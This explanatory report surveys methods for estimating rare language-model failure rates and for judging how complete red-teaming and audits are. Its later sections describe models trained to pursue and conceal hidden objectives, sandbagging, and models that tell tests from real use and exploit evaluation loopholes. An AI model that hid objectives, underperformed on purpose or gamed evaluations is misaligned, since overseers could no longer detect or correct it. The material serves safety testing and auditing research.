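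The advantage was less clear in a simple game in which an agent had to avoid traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better play reduced it by a factor of 15. Training for predictability did better only after the researchers corrected both sets of forecasts for systematic error.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Earlier attempts on these prompts had left the models unable to reply normally.

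A model might also learn to score well without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

These are early results with models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The training also needs examples of the rare, dangerous prompts in its simulated deployments, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds of prompts it had trained on. So it can make forecasts more reliable for dangers that developers have already sampled, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with kinds of prompts nobody has collected. Importance sampling, which tests more of the prompts likely to cause failures, can measure rare failures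 directly, but Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting for severe ones because deliberately causing many of them may be dangerous even in a test.

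## Estimating failure rates too small to count

When a failure is too rare to count, testers can change the model or its prompts to make the failure common, measure how often it occurs, and correct the result to estimate the rate for the real model. This method can estimate rates below about one failure in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives for replaying conversations. It also measures the failure itself, whereas extreme-value forecasting extends a trend from less risky prompts. Researchers have used such methods to estimate rates as low as one in a billion, though so far only in small models.

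### Importance sampling

Take one fixed prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model answers with the text x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the total probability of all the harmful answers:

P = sum of p(x) × h(x)

Suppose testers also have a modified model that writes harmful answers more often, and that its probability of writing x is q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

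P = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

This is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the modified model. Testers can draw answers from that model, give each harmful answer the weight p(x) / q(x) and each harmless one zero, and average the results. Statisticians call this importance sampling. To find a weight, a program runs the answer through both models and compares the probabilities they assign to its tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces one at a time. The estimate is right on average as long as the modified model could write every harmful answer that the real model could.

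Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers and the modified model fails half the time. If the modification makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, that factor is 5,000, and each failure has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the modified model will be failures, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

The number of failures varies by chance, so this estimate has a typical relative error of about 4.5%. Counting failures in 500 answers from the real model would give a relative error of about 450%. About 95% of such tests would find no failures, and the rest would give a rate at least 20 times too high. Counting would need about 5 million answers to be as precise as this estimate.

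Equal weights are the ideal case. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula for the variance that we can rearrange as

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × N)

where r is the modified model's failure rate, N is the number of answers and D measures how unequal the failures' weights are. With equal weights, D is zero. If the modified model also failed every time, the error would vanish and a single answer would give the exact rate. Nobody can build that model directly, because doing so requires knowing the rate in advance.

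Unequal weights can make an estimate badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the real model's failures take two equally common forms, and the modified model writes the first in 49.9% of its answers and the second in 0.1%. It still fails half the time, but the relative error rises from 4.5% to about 71%. In about 61% of tests with 500 answers, the second form never appears. The observed weights are then all equal, which looks ideal, but the estimate is about half the true rate.

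Long answers make this harder because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A 1% difference at each of 1,000 tokens can compound to a factor of about 21,000.

### Building an unsafe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why such estimates are useful. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without trying to bypass the models' refusals. Each model answered each request once deterministically, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered harmfully at least once.

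| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge scored the answers, and its false alarms may account for some of the increase. They are probably not the main cause, because the differences between the models were large.

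Angell and colleagues built their modified models with activation steering. They recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on safe and unsafe examples. They then added the average difference between the two sets to the model's activations, which pushes it towards unsafe answers. Stronger steering produces more failures but also more uneven weights. The researchers could soften the steering by blending the steered model's token probabilities with the real model's, or by letting the real model take over after the first few tokens, since every later token then has a ratio of exactly 1. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and kept them for the rest.

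The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. But they checked their estimates against counts from 10,000 answers, which would contain only about one failure at that rate, so the evidence is much better for rates of 1 in 100 than for 1 in 10,000.

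Even an accurate failure rate for one prompt may not predict how often users will see the failure, because rewording the request can change the rate. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to elicit harm. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate rose from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000 with the most harmful rewording.

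Steering requires examples of the unsafe behaviour, and choosing its settings requires some actual failures, which may be unavailable if the failure is rare enough. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by retraining a copy of the model to pursue something related to the failure that is easier to measure. For example, if the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, training could reward any delete command, even though most would not complete the failure. A penalty discourages the copy from straying too far from the original, and the program strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

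The reward can safely cover some harmless behaviour, since the tester gives harmless answers a weight of zero. But it must not leave out a common route to the failure, because the copy might then almost never take that route, and the estimate would be too low despite the penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 rare events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, they needed only 128 answers per estimate after training. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of 16 of the truth. That error is large, but small enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million one. For events involving particular tokens, with probabilities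 between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

These were written outputs from small models. For agents, testers would also need to simulate responses from users and tools. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user but have not tried it.

### Copying the promising answers

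Evaluators can also leave the model unchanged and vary how much effort goes into each partial answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method adapted from physics simulations.

Suppose a model has begun 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, ten of them look like they may turn toxic. The program keeps 500 of the 990 ordinary answers and divides the total weight of all 990, which is 0.99, among those it keeps. It makes a total of 500 copies from the other ten and divides their combined weight of 0.01 equally, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The copies continue in different ways. If 50 of them turn out toxic and no other answers do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.001. In practice, the program repeats the sorting and copying several times during each answer.

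A bad guess about which partial answers are promising doesn't bias the result, but it can waste sampling effort. Liu and colleagues found that, on one story prompt, sorting partial answers by toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because the first few words rarely indicate how an answer will continue. Sorting by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity later worked better.

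The true rate for that prompt was about 1.2 in 100,000. With three of the better settings, the average of 40 runs was within 5% of that rate. Single runs were far less reliable, with a standard deviation at least 1.6 times the true rate. The best setting was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

The method's clearest advantage is that testers can reuse the answers when they change their definition of a failure. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. With the better settings, re-scoring the old answers gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods tuned to the narrower definition, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because they had seldom produced the newly included stories.

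### Amplify, locate, estimate

Developers often train a model to stop a particular failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the change this training made to the model to estimate how rare the failure has become. In the main example, a model writes code to compare two secret passwords. The safe code always takes the same time to run, while an ordinary comparison can reveal information through its timing. After the training, the model writes the ordinary, unsafe comparison so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically contain none.

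The method begins by amplifying the failure. Let M be the model before the training and N the model afterwards. At each step, the program gives a possible next token u the probability

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values reverse the effect of the training and go beyond M. If the training reduced the odds of an unsafe token from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds by ten, so at α = 2 the unsafe token is as likely as the safe one.

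The next step is to choose α. If it is too low, there are hardly any failures to measure. If it is too high, nearly every answer fails, so the failure rate can no longer grow at the same pace and stops being useful for estimating the rates at lower values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues generate some answers at each of several values and calculate how far the amplified model has moved from M. This requires only token probabilities, so nobody has to judge the answers. They use this distance as a rough stand-in for the failure rate and pick the highest α in the range where the distance still grows steadily. In the password example, that α was 4.5.

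Finally, they estimate the real rate from a single judged batch. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12.1%. Each failed answer's token probabilities also show how quickly that answer becomes more likely as α rises. Averaging this over the failures gives the slope s at which the logarithm of the failure rate is rising. If the slope stays constant, the rate at any lower value β is

P(β) = 0.121 × e^((β − 4.5) × s)

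If s were 1.6, for example, the trained model, at β = −1, would fail about 1.8 times in 100,000. If the slope were 10% lower, the estimate would be 2.4 times as high, because the line extends so far.

Reichherzer and colleagues used ALE to estimate 41 failure rates in versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and 37 of the estimates fell within a factor of three of direct counts. The rarest failures occurred about once in 100,000 answers. Counting failures that rare can require judging hundreds of thousands of answers. ALE required judging up to about 1,000, though it also used a larger number of unjudged answers. Some direct counts contained as few as five failures, so imprecision in the counts may explain part of the disagreement.

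The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which is a useful check because it doesn't assume a constant slope. Importance sampling worked well on short pieces of code, where each failure took a single form. A version that used extra judged answers to choose α was off by a median factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but needed about four times as many judged answers.

Longer pieces of code could fail in several ways, and the amplified model didn't always fail in the same ways as the trained model. In one such case, the importance-sampling estimate was about 75 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE also had some large errors, including one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. When two estimates differ greatly, the sample may have missed a form of the failure, or the slope may not be constant.

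ALE builds on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which measured the failure rate at several points between a model and a less safe version and extended a line through them. Both methods need the less safe version. ALE also depends on training having changed how often the failure occurs, so it may not help with a failure the developer never tried to remove.

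### When the prompt is rare

Holding the prompt fixed leaves out models that fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt at this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three tiny models and always took the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. The prompts were random strings of tokens drawn from eight sources, such as English words or pieces of computer code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose one particular token next.

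Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts from each source through each model to find the true rates, and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 model runs to estimate these rates, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

They compared importance sampling over prompts with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for prompts that make the target token more likely, then weights them by how often they would occur naturally. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary prompts to estimate how often they would become extreme enough to produce the token. One version of this method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 real samples provide about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

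Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling works only if the search finds a prompt that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that is impractical to reverse. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues for methods that don't rely on finding bad inputs, because there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

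The failures in these experiments are very different from a chatbot's real failures. A developer worried about one token could block it, and real prompts are not strings of independently chosen tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both points and suggest that a failure could instead be defined by how another AI model classifies a longer answer.

### Scoring the estimates

It isn't obvious how to decide which of two estimates of a tiny rate is better. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimates zero and two in a million are equally far away, but zero is a much more dangerous mistake. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true rate p with the formula

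p/q − log(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so the formula penalizes underestimates more. It gives no usable score when the estimate is zero, which was common. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a correction fitted to the true rates. A tester who doesn't know the true rate could not make that correction.

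*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets users choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. It also introduces a method that moves a set of activations step by step towards those that would produce the target token. On Wu and Hilton's test, the best method depended on the penalty. When the penalties for the two errors were roughly equal, the new method came first in two of the three models and tied in the other. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method of recombining activations did better because it tended to estimate too high.

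For release decisions about a severe harm, a method that tends to overestimate is safer, although its estimates, like upper limits, can distort a ranking of harms. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered across tokens, so a low estimate for a single failure would not be very reassuring.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Engineers have long used it to estimate how often structures fail. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts the method by using learned representations to define the stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to chatbots with a system called RARETRAP, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

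One of the failures they study is an extremely long answer, of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The program sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. By slightly altering these, it finds 900 more prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100. It then keeps the longest tenth of the new set and repeats the process. Each stage selects the top 10% of the previous one, so the failure rate is

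P = 0.1^k × (share of the last set that fails)

where k is the number of completed stages. If the program completes four stages and 30% of the answers in the last set fail, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.00003. This takes 4,600 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have only about a 13% chance of containing even one failure.

On one set of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting had an estimated rate of about 3.4 in 10,000. The program raised the required length from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally 20,000. GPT-5.4's rate on the same prompts was about 1.3 in 100.

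Eshra and colleagues say that these figures are not estimates of prevalence. Their program has to alter prompts slightly, so it starts with 200 random numbers and uses a separate small language model to convert them into 40 tokens. Changing the numbers a little gives a similar prompt, but the tokens need not form a question that a person would ask. The rates also depend heavily on which small model converts the numbers, because each produces a different set of prompts. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of endless repetition was about 5 in 100 with one small model and 9 in 10,000 with another.

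Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures", which are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. They checked the estimates against ordinary random sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs agreed each time. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees, as the length of an answer does. An agent either deletes a database or doesn't, so a tester would have to find some measure of how close it came. If the agent usually deletes databases without first scoring high on that measure, the stages would lead the search in the wrong direction.

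### Bounds that cannot be too high

All these estimates can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for computing a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate for one prompt.

A model's possible answers form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The model gives every branch a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that partial answer. The program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. Whenever the judge marks a partial answer as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total. It never counts the same branch twice, so the total can't exceed the true failure rate, even if it has explored little of the tree.

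The method requires the model's token probabilities and, to guide the search, its internal activations. If the activations misguide the search, the bound will be weaker but still valid. The method also requires a judge whose verdict of harmful can't be reversed by anything the model writes later. This suits a leaked password but not an answer that later context makes harmless. The bound is guaranteed only for harm as the judge defines it. In one experiment, the judge counted any answer containing one of three chemical names as harmful, whatever else the answer said.

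To prove that a model is safe, testers need an upper bound on its failure rate, because a lower bound can only prove that the model fails too often. Nazeri and colleagues still get their upper bound from ordinary sampling. Using 1,000 tokens, they showed that one model's failure rate on a request about explosives was at least 6 in 10 million. With the same number of tokens, ordinary sampling put the upper limit at about 5 in 100, with 95% confidence. That is about 80,000 times the lower limit, and the true rate could lie anywhere between the two. Using more tokens would reduce the upper limit, but only at the rate given by the rule of three.

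### Comparing the methods

The lowest rates in the table come from very different tests, and the smallest are from small models and simple failures.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rate reached | Source of rarity covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: Angell and colleagues | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Unusual answers to a fixed prompt | Close to counts from 10,000 answers for most prompts |
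| Retraining: Yang and colleagues | Model weights, plus training | 1 in a billion | Unusual answers to a fixed prompt | Usually within a factor of 16 below 1 in 10 million |
| Weighted ensemble: Liu and colleagues | Partial answers and activations | About 1 in 100,000 | Unusual answers to a fixed prompt | Single runs vary by at least 1.6 times the true rate |
| ALE: Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of two versions | About 1 in 100,000 | Unusual answers to a fixed prompt | Median of about a factor of 1.4 |
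| Search or extrapolation: Wu and Hilton | Model internals | 1 in a billion | Unusual prompts | Varies widely, with many zeros from searches for the rarest outputs |
| Stepwise activations: Parulekar and Liu | Model internals | 1 in a billion | Unusual prompts | Little overall bias, but scattered |
| RARETRAP: Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and answers only | About 2 in 10,000 | Unusual prompts from an artificial set | Agreed with ordinary sampling in four checks |
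| Guaranteed bound: Nazeri and colleagues | Token probabilities and activations | Bounds far below 1 in a billion | Unusual answers to a fixed prompt | Never too high, but possibly far too low |

An outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial model can use RARETRAP but none of the other methods. Developers have the access the other methods require, but they would have to show that the methods work on models far larger than those in the table. None of the methods shows how common a failure is in real use unless the prompts reflect what users send.

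Every method in the table also needs a definition of the failure and a judge that can recognise it. The judge determines which answers get a weight, which prompts reach the next stage and which branches add to the bound. A team could estimate to within a few percent how often GPT-4o gives dangerous instructions and still not learn that it sometimes imitates the user's voice, because the judge would count those replies as harmless.

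The searches sometimes find an unfamiliar route to a defined harm. Nazeri and colleagues' program found that one model occasionally began an answer with "IAA" and then gave the harmful information. But a kind of harm that is missing from the judge's instructions has to be discovered another way, such as through open-ended testing or an incident. After that, testers who saved the answers from a weighted-ensemble run can start by judging those again for the new harm, since the real model wrote them.

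## Judging whether the search was thorough

A team running an open-ended search has to decide when to stop without knowing which failures it has missed. The failures it has found provide some evidence. If nearly every new failure is of a familiar type, the team has probably found most of what its methods can find, but if many types have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

### Types seen only once

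Suppose testers have recorded 400 failures and sorted them into types, and 12 of those types contain a single failure. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about

12 / 400 = 3%

*The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives the general formula. If n₁ species appear exactly once in a random sample of N animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁/N. Good credited the formula to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

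To see why it works, let pᵢ be the share of all failures that are of type i. The next failure is new if it is of type i and none of the first N were, so the chance of a new type is

sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^N

The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives almost the same expression as above, so testers can estimate that expression by dividing the number of types they saw once by N, without knowing any of the shares.

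*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to study facts that appear only once in a model's training data, quotes a guarantee of its accuracy. For a sample of 400 failures, it guarantees only that the estimate will be within about 26 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take more than 250,000 failures. The usual error is much smaller than the guarantee allows, because the guarantee has to cover every possible mix of types, but the 3% figure is still approximate.

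The 3% is a share of failures, not of prompts. If the 400 failures came from 100,000 prompts, about 12 in every 100,000 prompts would produce a failure of a type the testers never saw. A service that answers 10 million similar prompts a day would then have about 1,200 such failures a day.

### From rainforests to software

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software. Böhme treated each path an input takes through the code as a species, and a path that crashes the software as a separate species. The chance of finding a new path is then an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. This limit is useful when the fuzzer has found no crashes.

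In Böhme's example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-reading library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so about seven inputs in a million would reveal a new path. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the rate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery would have suggested that new paths were becoming more common, because it was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second.

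Böhme also estimated the total number of paths. The formula squares the number of types seen once, divides that by double the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number of types already found. If four of the red team's types had appeared twice, the formula would add 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 undiscovered types. For the picture library, it estimated about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after a day. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the one-day estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

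Researchers have since used such methods on language models, mostly for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a model has that hasn't yet appeared in its answers, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which is closer to safety testing, estimates how often a machine-learning system will face conditions that have too few examples in its data.

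*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that catalogues of language-model errors give the final number of types but not how that number grew as researchers examined more errors. A red team that has recorded 400 failures could plot this growth by counting the types in random subsets of 100, 200 and 300, and then in the full set. If the curve is still climbing steeply at 400, the team has good reason to keep searching.

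### Comparing two teams' lists

Two teams that search separately can also estimate what they missed. Say one team finds 30 types of failure, the other finds 20, and 12 types are on both lists. The smaller list contains 12 of the other team's 30 types, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the types that exist, the total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The teams have found 38 types between them, so about 12 remain.

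Biologists use the same calculation to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many of those they catch again. Software engineers adopted it in 1992, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, to estimate how many faults remained in a document after several people had inspected it. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, credit Eick and colleagues with the idea, but warn that even usually accurate versions of the method sometimes give extreme errors, which makes any single estimate hard to trust.

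The method also tends to underestimate how many defects remain, which makes a search look more complete than it is. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute such underestimates to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*).

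One of these assumptions is that all types of failure are equally easy to find. Suppose the model has another 50 types that neither team could find. The teams would still report 30, 20 and 12, and the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 100.

The searches must also be independent. Teams that have read the same papers or use the same AI attacker tend to find and miss the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Giving each team different topics reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If the overlap fell from 12 types to three, for example, the estimate would rise to 200. Dividing up the topics is still a sensible way to search, but a planner who also wants an estimate could reserve one area for both teams to explore.

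### Categories and sampling

Both estimates depend on how people sort failures into types. If a reviewer decides that eight of the 12 single failures are variants of known types, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 3% to 1%. Conversations lack the exact labels that a fuzzer's paths have, and the reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 search often had to choose "Other". A team should therefore write its sorting rules before counting, and have two people sort the same failures to see how much the estimate changes.

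Good's formula also requires a random sample, but red teamers reuse attacks that work. If they produced another 400 failures by rewording known attacks, the estimate would fall to 1.5%, even though nobody had searched anywhere new. Counting each type at most once per tester would reduce this distortion.

A search that builds on its own successes can also speed up suddenly. After ten minutes, Böhme's fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A red team might see a similar jump when it finds a way past a model's refusals.

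Even with perfect sampling, the result applies only to the source of the sample. Böhme's estimates cover inputs the fuzzer could generate, and a red team's 3% refers to the next failure the red team will find, not the next one a user will meet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes applying the formula to reports from people who test software before its release. If these testers resemble future users, the share of reports describing a bug that nobody else reported estimates the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered one.

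This estimate is at least as high as the true figure only on average, though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it an upper bound. When they simulated 25 reports from software with 20 equally common bugs, it was at least that high in 53% of the samples. The estimate also applies only to the software as tested. If one bug stops half the users before they reach another, repairing the first exposes all users to the second. As with clean trials, testers must restart the count after each repair.

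### When a low estimate is no comfort

Neither formula accounts for severity. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in response to one ordinary prompt in 10 million, a search with 100,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of finding this failure. In the other 99% of searches, the testers' counts are the same as if the failure did not exist, so a low estimate is almost no evidence that the failure is absent.

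The Good–Turing estimate can be very different when severe failures are counted separately. If ten of the 400 failures were severe and each was of a different type, the estimate for severe failures would be 10/10, or 100%, compared with 3% for all failures. The next severe failure would probably be of a new type. If the team has found no severe failures, it can't calculate this estimate.

### Planting failures to test the searchers

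A developer can check the searchers more directly by planting failures in a model and asking them to find the failures without telling them what was planted. If the searchers find 8 of 20 planted failures, their detection rate is 40%. If they also find 12 natural ones, the model probably has about 30 natural failures, provided the natural ones are as hard to find as the planted ones. Unlike the earlier estimates, this check can include severe failures that appear only in unusual situations, because the developer chooses what to plant.

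Anthropic ran such a test as an auditing game in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers, then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. People can therefore find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to say how often, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In another 2025 game, testers without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were sandbagging.

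Teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

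| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations from the default seeds | 30.9% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by another AI | 58.0% |
| AI-written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| AI-written openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Answers from the model when steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

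Plain text worked best, probably because the models had learned to hide their behaviours when replying as an assistant in a chat. Steering hurt the search because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Petri, the program that acts out test scenarios, also distracted the investigator. Its default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which none of the planted behaviours closely resembled. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. They identified excessive deference to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs compared with 60. A team might therefore do better by having some investigators read the summaries and others work without them.

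Investigators sometimes missed a behavior even when they had evidence of it. Petri's summaries clearly described one model growing more enthusiastic during conversations, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

A real audit would be harder in one respect, because nobody would know that there was a single behaviour to find, and someone would have to check all ten guesses, most of which would be false alarms. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and had a limited budget for each run. The results are better for comparing tools than for predicting what a well-equipped team would find now.

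An average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. A rate of 50% may mean that each failure has an even chance of being found in any audit, or that auditors always find the same half of the failures and never the rest. Ten audits would find nearly everything in the first case but only half in the second. Developers should therefore report the rate for each kind of planted failure.

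### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

In AuditBench, the average success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and were then trained more strongly not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best represents future models.

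Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared ways of planting a behaviour in a model while keeping its strength roughly equal. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military, then tried to identify them with tools that read a model's internal activity. Quirks mixed into a stage of the model's original training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. Natural failures also arise during ordinary training, so a team that practises on quirks added afterwards may overestimate its detection rate.

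Planting can also make a failure unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a failure often damages a model's general abilities. One set of models had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, but training had also taught them to answer only yes or no. When an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. After the researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, one of the tools for reading internal activity improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

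A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) chose seven of AuditBench's smaller models for an experiment based on how clearly each showed its intended behaviour. The success rates above come from larger models, all of which showed their behaviours more often than the unaltered model. Still, a developer should confirm that a planted failure occurs before blaming anyone for missing it.

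Kane and colleagues also studied natural behaviours. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it has no means of doing so. They saw no sign of this on their own test prompts, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger it. They trained the model on examples of the behaviour while letting only 5% of its adjustable parameters change. The behaviour reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found, the figure was zero.

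This technique can reveal a hidden tendency without the prompt that triggers it, but the tester has to suspect the behaviour first. It also suggests that using natural failures as the hidden targets would be a fairer way to measure detection rates. A developer could give new searchers an old model with a failure that came to light only after release. The developer would need a failure it had not publicised, because many searchers would probably already know about a famous case such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

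### What real use reveals

Any search will miss some failures. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Developers therefore need ways to find failures after release.

Developers can study real conversations without having staff read them all, by using an AI model to remove identifying details, group similar conversations and show staff only a description of each group. Hiding very small groups protects privacy, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them, but it also hides rare failures. If a developer hides groups of fewer than 1,000 conversations in a sample of a million, staff will not see any group that makes up less than 0.1% of the sample. The severe distortions of belief that Sharma and colleagues measured were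 rarer than that. A developer could let a few authorised people examine small groups that an AI judge marks as severe.

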